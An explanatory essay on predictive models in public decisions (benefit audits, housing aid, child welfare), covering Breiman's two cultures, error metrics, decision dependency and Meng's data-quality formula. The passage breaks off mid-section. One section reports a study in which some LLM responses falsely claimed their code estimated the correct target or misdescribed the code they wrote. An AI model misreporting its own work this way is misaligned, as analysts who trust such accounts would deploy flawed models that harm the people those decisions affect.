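# Human judgement, tested hypotheses and opaque models in data-driven public decisions

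## Models, experts and hypotheses: the terms of the disagreement

Public bodies decide which tax returns to audit, which restaurants to inspect, which defendants to release before trial and which benefit claims to pay. Officials have long made such decisions by applying written rules and their own judgement. Many agencies now also use a predictive model, which is a rule learned from past cases that turns recorded facts about a new case into a forecast. A model for benefit claims might use a claimant's earnings, household size and payment history to estimate the chance that the claim contains an error. The outcome that a model forecasts, here an error in the claim, is called its target.

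Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what justifies relying on such a forecast. Some appeal to the judgement of people who know the field, and others to a good record of correct forecasts. A third group wants the claims behind a decision to have survived a serious attempt to refute them.

### Training a model and testing it

An analyst trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, using a computer procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its forecasts match those outcomes as closely as its form allows. A close match is weak evidence that the model will forecast new cases well, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce chance patterns in its training cases, which is called overfitting. The analyst therefore sets aside some cases, called the test set, before training and scores the finished model only on those. If cases are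 scarce, the analyst can train the model repeatedly, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time to test it on, and average the errors.

In *Statistical Modeling*, the American statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a project from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in the Los Angeles Basin twelve hours ahead, to give earlier warning of days when children should stay off playgrounds. The analysts had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They trained on the first five years and tested on the last two. The project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

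The other project was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. The analysts had 30,000 compounds of known structure and randomly chose 5,000 for the test set. Standard methods worked poorly on the data, so the team studied how chlorine affects a spectrum and used that knowledge to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree, which is a branching sequence of such questions, then reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Breiman later argued for judging models by their results, but this early success depended a good deal on knowledge of chemistry.

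A randomly drawn test set measures a model's performance on more cases from the same pool. The ozone test set, which was split off by date, comes closer to an agency's situation, since an agency applies its model to future cases. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring, pointed out in reply to Breiman that even a good result on later years can stop holding, and Breiman agreed.

### Reading the errors

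Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong. A model flags 400 of the wrong claims and 950 of the correct ones.

| | Claim wrong | Claim correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 950 correct claims the model flags are false positives, and the 100 wrong claims it misses are false negatives. The model finds 80% of the wrong claims and flags only 10% of the correct ones. But only 400 of the 1,350 claims it flags are wrong, so an official who opens a flagged file will find nothing wrong about 70% of the time.

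The gap between 80% and 30% arises because wrong claims are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 were wrong and the model performed as before, it would flag 80 wrong claims and 990 correct ones, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. In the original example, the model classifies 89.5% of the claims correctly, while a clerk who flagged nothing would score 95%. Breiman made the same comparison for 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard formula that weights the recorded facts and adds them up, reduced it only to 17.4%, and he concluded that the formula was extracting little useful information.

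Most models give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which cases are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong claims but also produces more false positives. Calibration and ranking accuracy both describe the scores themselves and don't depend on the threshold. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 claims with a score of 30% turn out to be wrong. Ranking accuracy, usually reported as the "area under the curve" or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

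If the benefits model had only two scores, flag and no flag, its AUC would be 0.85. In pairs of one wrong and one correct claim, the wrong claim scores higher 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, and the two tie another 26% of the time, with ties counting half. So a model can have an AUC of 0.85 even if seven in ten inspections are wasted. It can also rank claims well but be badly calibrated. Halving every score doesn't change the order of the claims, and hence the AUC, but it makes every stated risk half what it should be. This is a problem for an office that weighs the cost of an inspection against the expected loss, but not for one that only wants to find the thousand most doubtful claims.

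### What makes a public decision high-stakes

People cannot opt out of these public decisions the way a shopper can leave a website whose suggestions they dislike. A benefit claimant has only one benefits office, and a defendant cannot choose another court. Errors also harm the people affected. Each of the 950 false positives may delay a payment to someone without savings, and each of the 100 false negatives may mean lost public money or a debt that the office later reclaims. How many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative is a policy decision that cannot be made from an AUC figure.

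Administrative law in most democracies also requires officials to explain consequential decisions to the people affected, who need the explanation to contest them (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*). "Your claim resembles claims that were wrong" is a doubtful explanation, because it doesn't identify a mistake in the claim itself.

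Some public uses of prediction have none of these features. The statistician Bradley Efron, another of Breiman's respondents, gave the example of the post office, which accepts any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly.

### Two kinds of opacity

Reasons are hard to give when nobody can follow how the facts led to the forecast. One cause is complexity. Breiman's best-known method, the random forest, grows perhaps a hundred decision trees, each from a slightly different sample of the cases and with some randomness in the choice of questions, and then takes a vote among them. A person can read any single tree but can't usefully read the combined vote of all hundred. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

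The other cause is secrecy. A vendor's model might be a ten-line table that adds up points, yet claimants cannot see it because the vendor treats it as a trade secret. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Compulsory publication would let claimants see how the points table works, but even if the whole forest were published, no one could say why it flagged a particular claim. Replacing the forest with a short formula would remove the complexity, but this would not help claimants if the formula were kept secret.

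How open a model is also depends on who is reading it. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) lists the specialised knowledge that data science requires as a source of opacity, alongside trade secrecy and conceptually difficult methods. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues class this tool as a "glass box" because auditors can inspect the weight on each fact, but a parent without statistical training may learn little from those weights. Even experts can fail to understand a system built from simple parts, such as a regression with thousands of variables or a benefits system with thousands of hand-written rules.

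### Hypotheses and significance tests

A hypothesis is a claim about how the world works that is stated before anyone examines the data and that the data could contradict. "Claimants with irregular hours make more errors because the form requires a fixed monthly wage" is a substantive hypothesis because it names a cause and implies that a better form would reduce errors.

A statistical significance test is much narrower in scope. The analyst starts with a null hypothesis, for example that the error rate is the same for claimants with irregular hours and those with regular hours. The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a conventional limit, often 5%, the analyst calls the difference statistically significant.

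Rejecting the null hypothesis does not establish what caused the difference. People with irregular hours may also move house more often, or inspectors may check them more. The difference may also be trivial. With half a million claims in each group, error rates of 5.0% and 5.1% give a p-value of about 0.02, for a gap of one claim in a thousand. Even the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends significance tests, denies in *Severe Testing* (2025) that significance by itself warrants a substantive theory. A single significant result also counts for little. Mayo notes in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern tests, wanted an experiment that would rarely fail to produce such a result.

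Analysts have often confused the two. Breiman recalled a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in faculty salaries. The regression included 25 measures of academic performance, the coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination. He complained that questions about the study's design should have come first, including whether the data could answer the question at all.

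People can also mistake a pattern in a predictive model for a cause. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree of delays in the state's criminal cases. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. He made no comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. The tree showed only that cases took longer there, and nobody had tested the judge's explanation.

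### The two cultures and the end of theory

Breiman's essay, subtitled "The Two Cultures", introduced the usual terms of the modern dispute. Analysts in the data modelling culture, where he placed 98% of statisticians, assume a formula for the process that generated the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Analysts in the algorithmic culture treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on a test set.

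Breiman's main charge against the majority was that its conclusions describe the formula, and describe nature only if the formula imitates it well, which the usual checks cannot establish. In his simulation with seven variables, a straight-line model passed standard tests until the true relation was extremely curved. Rival formulas can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations will typically come within 1% of the smallest error but differ on which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories of one event.

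He recommended forests for prediction. They beat single trees on all ten of his data sets, but the gain varied: the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% in classifying diabetes cases. He inferred that accuracy generally requires complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) disputes this for problems with noisy outcomes. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) repeats at length his call for a change of culture.

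Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that with enough data "Correlation is enough", and that scientists could stop framing hypotheses and let algorithms find the patterns. He pointed to Google, which ranked pages and matched advertisements without a theory of either, and to the biologist Craig Venter, who had found thousands of unknown species by sequencing seawater but could say almost nothing else about them. Three days later, CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post on a Princeton blog, called the essay a new low point for the magazine's accuracy.

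Breiman's argument gives Anderson little support. Breiman wrote that he had never worked on a project that began with a lot of data and no objective, and he wanted information about causes as well as forecasts. Anderson's commercial examples also come from a setting where mistakes have minor consequences. A badly matched advertisement harms almost nobody, and nobody is owed an explanation for it.

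### Three positions

Among Breiman's critics, the British statistician David Cox came closest to the view that one should rely on experts. In his comment printed with Breiman's essay, he preferred to start from a question or hypothesis. He wanted a model to connect with background knowledge and to have parameters that mean something in the subject, and he ranked closeness of fit below these. He did not defend unaided judgement, which Paul Meehl's comparison of clinical and statistical prediction had called into question in 1954.

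Cox's best argument is that forecasts are often for conditions unlike those that produced the data, and then somebody has to understand the underlying process. An example is forecasting how cutting medical X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates. Breiman conceded this, and his concession matters for public bodies because an office that redesigns its form or changes its eligibility rules creates such new conditions. But Cox's approach lacks a safeguard against experts who are sure and mistaken, like the judge in Colorado.

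Breiman held that predictive accuracy on a test set is the criterion of a good model. He wrote that he would adopt a new method once someone had proved it better. This standard appeals to an agency because outsiders can check the result, and neither seniority nor an elegant theory changes the number of errors. But the test measures accuracy only on the recorded outcome, and only for cases like those in the test set. If the agency's records contain only the errors that inspectors happened to look for, a model can score well by predicting where inspectors look.

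Mayo represents the third position, that one should rely only on what has survived a test designed to refute it. Developing an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper, she holds that data are evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and would very probably not have agreed so well had it been false. Much ordinary practice fails the second requirement. If an analyst compares forty independent pairs of groups, none of which really differ, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 87%, so finding one is poor evidence of a real difference. Refuting a weak alternative is also poor evidence for a claim. For example, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black but barely supports the claim that 90% of them are white.

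Mayo holds that good performance is necessary but not sufficient for a severe test. On that view, a trial on a later year's claims can severely test the hypothesis that the benefits model ranks such claims well, but it does not test the hypothesis that inspecting flagged cases reduces error. Many Bayesian statisticians reject her premise. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each rival hypothesis, however many comparisons the analyst tried.

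The greater difficulty for a public body is practical, because severe tests take time, some are impossible to run, and new claims arrive every day. Working analysts mix their standards. Passi and Jackson, who spent six months with a corporate data science team, describe colleagues there settling a result's credibility sometimes by performance figures and sometimes by expert judgement. Breiman similarly thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject when the data are too thin to support predictions but officials must still set a policy.

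## Writing down the decision, the hypothesis and the prediction target

Suppose a city council wants fewer tenants to lose their homes, and its housing office can afford to help only some of those who fall behind with the rent. The goal "prevent homelessness" doesn't specify what a model should predict. Before the office trains one, it has to write down which decision the forecast will inform and why a better forecast would leave fewer people without a home.

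### The decision and the chain of causes

The office might write, "Every Monday, a caseworker reviews the tenants who contacted us in the past week and, for each one, pays part of the arrears, refers the tenant to a debt adviser or does nothing. We judge the result by whether the household still has its home twelve months later."

Each of these details limits the model. A court record that takes a month to arrive can't inform Monday's decision. If debt advice is an option, a forecast of what happens without any help doesn't show whether advice or money would help more. The office also can't check this week's forecasts for at least a year.

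The office should also write down what it would do without a model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term it takes from Johnson and Zhang. It means the manual rules, usually fixed priority categories, that an agency would otherwise apply. When Johnson and Zhang studied housing vouchers, they found categories that mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about which poor people deserve help, and that weren't tied to any stated housing outcome.

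Program evaluators connect an agency's resources to its final goal in a diagram called a program logic model. For the rent payments it could run as follows:

1. The office has the staff, the money and records that arrive in time.
2. The model ranks households by their risk of losing their home more accurately than caseworkers do now.
3. Caseworkers change whom they help because of the ranking.
4. The payments prevent some of those households from losing their homes.
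5. Fewer households in the city become homeless, and landlords don't simply evict other tenants instead.

Each of these lines is a hypothesis, because data could contradict it, and the project fails if any of them is false. A good score on a test set supports only the second. The third turned out to be false in a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe. Randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme had the highest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored the advice.

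Results in education are mixed too. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on students. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An early warning is useful only if the school then has effective help to offer the student.

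Liu and colleagues conclude that installing a model is itself a change of policy, which an agency should evaluate by its effect on people's lives. They would also count what the model costs to buy, run and maintain, because the agency could spend that money on something else, such as more rent payments in the housing office's case.

### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) called these "prediction policy problems" in a paper of that name. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. A forecast is not enough to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, because that decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

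The difference can be written as a formula. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct gain or loss from acting. It depends on Y, so a forecast of Y helps to estimate it. The second term contains ∂Y/∂D, the causal effect of the decision on the outcome. This effect is zero for the umbrella, since carrying one doesn't change whether it rains, but a rain dance is worth doing only if it makes rain more likely.

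Choosing which benefit claims to inspect is like the umbrella case, because opening a file doesn't change whether the claim was wrong when it arrived. To know whether a new form would reduce errors, the office needs a causal claim.

*Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* defines the payoff from prescribing antibiotics. Treating a bacterial infection has a benefit α, and every prescription does harm β to public health. If p is the chance that a patient's infection is bacterial, a prescription is worth αp − β on average, so the doctor should prescribe when p is above β/α. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Policymakers' values for α and β are generally unknown, so the study looks for prescribing rules that treat as many bacterial infections as before with fewer prescriptions, which is an improvement whatever the two values are.

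This example still relies on the causal assumption that treatment has the same benefit α for every patient with a bacterial infection. Doctors can use knowledge from other sources to defend this assumption, but a housing office usually knows much less about the effect of a rent payment.

The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper is hip and knee replacement. Patients endure a painful recovery before they benefit, so an operation on someone who soon dies is largely wasted. The model forecast which patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, would die between one and twelve months after surgery. By the paper's calculation, operating on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

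Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that the same plan would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or 79% of those turned away. They also object that the model predicts death but not benefit. It treats all patients with the same risk of dying as if they would gain equally from a new joint, although some will have severe complications and some will recover more slowly. They concede that their objections are weaker if the plan affects only the 1% of patients at highest risk.

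They also report finding no problem in which the best intervention can be chosen without causal modelling. Antibiotic prescribing comes close, but it falls outside the class of systems they criticise because it concerns an infection the patient already has.

Analysts often choose a predictive model to avoid this argument. *Position* (2024), a paper in defence of causal models, observes that researchers who do so often act on or discuss the results as if the model were causal. Dropping a causal model's assumptions about interventions turns it into a predictive one. The causal version implies more, so it can be falsified in more ways, while critics hold the predictive version to a lower standard. An agency that intends to act on the forecast still relies on the dropped assumptions, but they are no longer written down.

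### Choosing the outcome to predict

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sets three minimum conditions for using a model in high-stakes decisions. The model must be valid, meaning it predicts what its designers intend it to predict. It must fit the values of the people it affects, including fairness and privacy. And it must be reliable, giving stable results over time and when different people use it. The paper treats validity as a precondition for judging fairness, because it is hard to say whether a forecast is fair without knowing what it predicts.

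They trace invalid models to problems with the inputs, the population or the target. An input is suspect if no plausible causal path links it to the outcome, as when developers claim to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The input need not cause the outcome directly. Race, for instance, is an established risk factor for death from COVID-19, and one plausible path runs through access to health care. The population is wrong if the training cases differ from those the agency will decide, and the target is wrong if the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters.

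The best-known failure of this last kind is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra support to people with complex needs. The programmes were meant for the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted health-care costs. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

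At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick White patients, and the algorithm, which forecast cost, gave them lower scores. The paper estimated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the algorithm on more cost data could not have revealed the problem, because it forecast cost well.

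To find such gaps before training, Coston and colleagues propose that designers imagine an oracle that could answer any question about the future and decide what they would ask it. The designers then compare that question with the outcomes in their records. For a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate, they might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

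The agency's records contain no such outcome. They show whether someone reported the family again, but people sometimes report families whose children are safe and fail to report children who are not. People are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk. Removing a child from home is a more serious event, but the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. The proposed protocol also includes questions about causes, inputs and population. It is an outline that its designers had not yet tried out with agencies.

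The housing office's oracle question would be, "Will this household lose its home in the next twelve months if we don't help?" Court eviction orders are a poor proxy for the answer, since some tenants leave under pressure before any hearing. Even a perfect record of who lost their home would not settle the question, because the office helped some of the households, and the record would not show what would have happened to them without that help.

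### How past help distorts the records

Decision dependency is the distortion that results when past decisions changed the outcomes a model learns from. Suppose the office deals with three groups of 1,000 households each. In group A, the households have long-standing arrears; in group B, someone in each household recently lost a job; and in group C, the couples recently separated.

| Group | Lose home without help | Lose home with help | Helped in the past | Losses in the records |
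|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long arrears | 60% | 55% | any number | 55–60% |
| B: recent job loss | 30% | 10% | 800 | 14% |
| C: recent separation | 20% | 15% | none | 20% |

In group B, 80 of the 800 households that had help lost their homes (10%), as did 60 of the 200 that didn't (30%), for an overall rate of 14%. Nobody in group C had help, and 20% of its households lost their homes. A model trained on these records ranks C as higher risk than B, although B is at greater risk without help. It rates people who lose their jobs as fairly safe because the office paid the rent of most such households in the records.

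In general, if the office helped a share s of a group, the recorded loss rate is

s × (rate with help) + (1 − s) × (rate without help)

For group B this is 30% − 20% × s, which drops below group C's 20% once the office has helped more than half of group B. So the more consistently caseworkers had found the households that payments could save, the lower the model would rank those households.

A test set drawn from the same records cannot reveal the mistake, because a model that forecasts 14% for B and 20% for C will be perfectly calibrated on it. The harm comes only when the office uses the forecasts to decide whom to help. With money for 2,000 households, it would help A and C, and 1,000 households would lose their homes (550 in A, 300 in B and 150 in C). If it helped A and B instead, 850 households would lose their homes.

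Retraining on the new year's records would not solve the problem either. After a year of helping A and C but not B, the office would have records showing 30% for B and 15% for C, and the model would rank them correctly. The office would then switch back to helping B, and a year later the records would again make B look safe.

Wang and colleagues recount a similar case in medicine, in which a hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. These patients were more likely to go to intensive care, and the better care there had reduced their risk. In child welfare, Coston and colleagues warn that a model trained on recorded outcomes will screen out the families most likely to benefit from services.

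Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If the office decided that group A was beyond help and refused all its applications, 60% of its members would lose their homes, just as forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves, for a deliberately simple medical setting, that a model can harm patients this way. It recommends judging such models more by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes than by their accuracy.

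### Training on households that had no help

The simplest fix is to train the model only on households that the office did not help. In group B, 60 of those 200 households lost their homes (30%). In group C, 200 of 1,000 did (20%), so the ranking is now correct.

In symbols, let X be the recorded facts about a household, let T be 1 if the office helped and 0 if it did not, and let Y(0) be the outcome the household would have without help. The office wants the average of Y(0) for given X, and the repair relies on the equation

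E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The right-hand side is the average recorded outcome among unhelped households with the same facts, which the office can estimate. For the same purpose, the analyst can instead train on all households, with help as one of the inputs, and set that input to "no help" when forecasting. Or the analyst can weight each unhelped household by one divided by the chance that such a household went without help. In group B that chance is one in five, so each of the 200 unhelped households counts five times, and together they represent all 1,000.

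The equation holds only if nothing outside the records influenced both who got help and who would have lost their home without it. Suppose half the households in group B had no savings and a 45% risk of losing their home, while the other half had savings and a 15% risk, for an average of 30%. Caseworkers learned about savings by telephone but did not record the answers. If they helped all 500 households without savings and 300 of the others, the 200 unhelped households would all have savings. Only 15% of them would lose their homes, so the repaired model would again rank B below C.

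The records must also include unhelped households of every kind for which the office wants a forecast. If the office had helped all 1,000 households in group B, the records would contain no information about what happens to such households without help, and any figure the model gave for them would be an extrapolation from other groups. Helping one household must also not affect another, which may fail if two tenants want the same cheap flat.

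Data alone cannot prove that caseworkers used only recorded information, so the analyst has to ask them how they chose. If they also used unrecorded information, Coston and colleagues suggest calculating a range for the risk instead of a single figure.

### Zhang and Coston's test of language models

Analysts increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to write the code for predictive models, and often accept the LLMs' choices. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether this code corrects for decision dependency. They gave 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, definitions of the variables and ten rows of data, and asked for Python code.

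The tasks concerned reports to a child-welfare hotline, patients who might join a care-management programme, and jobseekers who might receive training. In each, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention. The four data sets were two synthetic sets of child-welfare records built with different patterns of risk, one synthetic set of health records, and employment data from a well-known American training experiment and a comparison group.

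The prompts came in seven versions. The least detailed described the setting and the data in general terms. Others explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the forecasts. The most detailed stated the target in mathematical notation, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure to follow. Zhang and Coston sent each version to each language model 30 times per data set and collected 9,240 responses. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code without running it. In the main check on the newer models, one of the researchers agreed with its assessment in 104 of 105 cases.

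The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right target.

| Prompt | Language models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | First six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Newer five | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of the decision | First six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain account of the decision | Newer five | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | First six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
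| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the employment data set because researchers have used it for decades to study causal methods, so it may have been in their training data. The newer models almost always produced the right code once the prompt included the purpose of the forecast, even if it didn't name the target. So these models needed a few sentences about the decision, which the agency is better placed to supply than any language model.

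The written explanations were an unreliable guide to the code. Without guidance, the newer models described the problem but left it uncorrected in the code in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health-care responses and 14% of employment responses. Of the 86 child-welfare responses of this kind, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would get a ranking with the same flaw as the housing office's.

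Other responses were misleading. When the prompts described the decision in plain language, 131 of 1,619 responses from the first six models contained a false claim to have estimated the right target or an inaccurate description of the model's code. The newer models produced 2 such responses out of 1,350.

The models also tended to write correct code without stating its assumptions. When told to train only on untreated cases, both sets of models almost always did so. But the first six named an assumption behind the procedure in only 2.4% of the correct responses, and the newer five in 21%. An analyst could easily use the corrected code without learning that the procedure fails if caseworkers acted on what they heard over the telephone. The experiment also did not examine the choice of outcome. The health-care task used cost as a stand-in for need, so even a perfect response would have repeated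 the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues see these problems as reasons to distrust a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes software that applies fixed eligibility rules, as well as models that direct police patrols to areas.

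From 387 articles, reports and web pages they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential, including the COMPAS tool for pre-trial risk and Allegheny County's child-welfare score. They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded target differs from what matters.
- The training cases differ from the cases the system will decide.
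- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that no technical change can fully remove.
- Proper explanations and appeals cost much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

As an example of the last, they cite a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life. It would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

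Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues argue that a system that does not live up to these claims lacks a minimum condition of legitimacy. They argue that the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a model, so new systems will probably share them. The flaws can be fixed, but the fixes remove the advantages that made prediction attractive. Measuring the effect of a loan decision, for example, can mean waiting years to see who repays. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to prove that a system is justified before it is deployed, whereas civil society now has to prove that the system does harm. The burden of proof is heaviest where the state decides, people have no alternative and the decision imposes a penalty.

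They suggest several alternatives: simpler models, reforms that make the resource less scarce, lotteries among qualified applicants, and priority categories. The early American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines used age bands, which reflected the risk of death, and gave health workers early access partly in recognition of the danger they had faced. The public could follow and dispute both reasons. Help can also go to whole neighbourhoods or schools. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works better than choosing such units only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

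Johnson and Zhang made the opposing case in 2022, arguing that the rules prediction would replace have vague aims and rest on categories that officials picked by intuition. Organised groups can lobby to have their members included, they argue, and hardly anyone tests whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues reply that simple formulas often match machine learning in accuracy, and that agencies could test their rules as well. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are better than the model. Like models, priority categories rely on proxies, and officials can misjudge who benefits. An objection that applies equally to the model and to the rule it would replace gives no reason to keep the rule. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

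Their evidence is also uneven. They checked seven objections against eight systems and rated the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, partly, they say, because developers are secretive. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often predictive systems fail in general. The Georgia State trial is a counterexample from student support, one of the fields they criticise, although it tested the whole advising scheme and did not test the forecasts separately.

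Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they claim that it fails "on its own terms", which is a matter of evidence. All four also contributed to Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on how agencies should design and test predictive systems as interventions.

The housing office could meet part of the burden of proof with a lottery, one of the alternatives on Wang and colleagues' list. If it has too little money for everyone who qualifies, it can allocate some of the payments this way. Chance would then decide who in that part of the scheme went without help, so caseworkers' unrecorded knowledge could not distort the comparison. All three groups would also include unhelped households, which the office could use to train a model.

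## Collecting data: who is recorded and what the records measure

Even with a lottery, the housing office would learn nothing about tenants who fall behind with the rent and never ask for help. Some of them don't know that the office exists, and others move out before anyone hears of the debt. An analyst who receives only the office's file can't tell from it that these people are missing.

### How a record comes to exist

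Caseworkers know how records enter the data. One might explain that most records begin with a telephone call, but that a large landlord now also sends a monthly list of every tenant who owes anything. The tenants on the list didn't ask for help, and many owe very little. An analyst who didn't know about the list would see a sudden increase in mild cases and might conclude that arrears in the city had become less serious.

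Analysts need to know why a field is blank. The field for a tenant's employer may be blank because the tenant has no job or refused to answer, the caseworker didn't ask, or the old software had no such field. A program that fills every blank with the most common value ignores these differences. If caseworkers tend to skip the question in cases they think hopeless, a blank will also predict eviction, but only until the office makes the field compulsory. Definitions also change. If the office raised the threshold for arrears from four weeks to eight in April, the number of tenants in arrears would drop that month even if nobody had paid.

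Records can also change after they are first published. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the percentage of doctor visits each week that are for flu-like illness. It collects the counts from nearly 3,000 health-care providers, some of which report late. Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that a week's figure takes at least two or three weeks to settle and that the CDC sometimes revises it months later. An analyst who tests a forecasting model on the settled figures gives the model information that no official had at the time. This is a form of leakage, which means training or testing a model with information that would not be available when the forecast is needed.

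### Meng's identity

A US agency once asked the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of the population or an administrative dataset covering 80% of it. In answer, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how far the average among recorded people lies from the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

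Here f is the share of the population that the dataset records, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer, which measures how much people's answers differ. The correlation between being recorded and the answer is ρ, which is zero if people with high and low answers are equally likely to be in the data.

To derive the formula, we give each person a number R, which is 1 if the dataset includes them and 0 if it doesn't, and call their answer G. The average of R is f, so the recorded average is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R, and dividing by f gives the formula. The formula is exact however people came to be recorded, provided the recorded answers are true.

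Suppose a dataset covers 1% of the population, the correlation is 0.005, and half the population would answer yes to some question, so σ is 0.5. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of the people who would say yes are in the data, against 0.95% of the others, a difference that would be hard to notice. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points.

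Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey on the 2016 US election and stated support for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so an analyst who relied on it would greatly overestimate the survey's accuracy.

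The next table applies the formula to other shares, again with half the population answering yes. Each cell gives the error and, in brackets, the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate.

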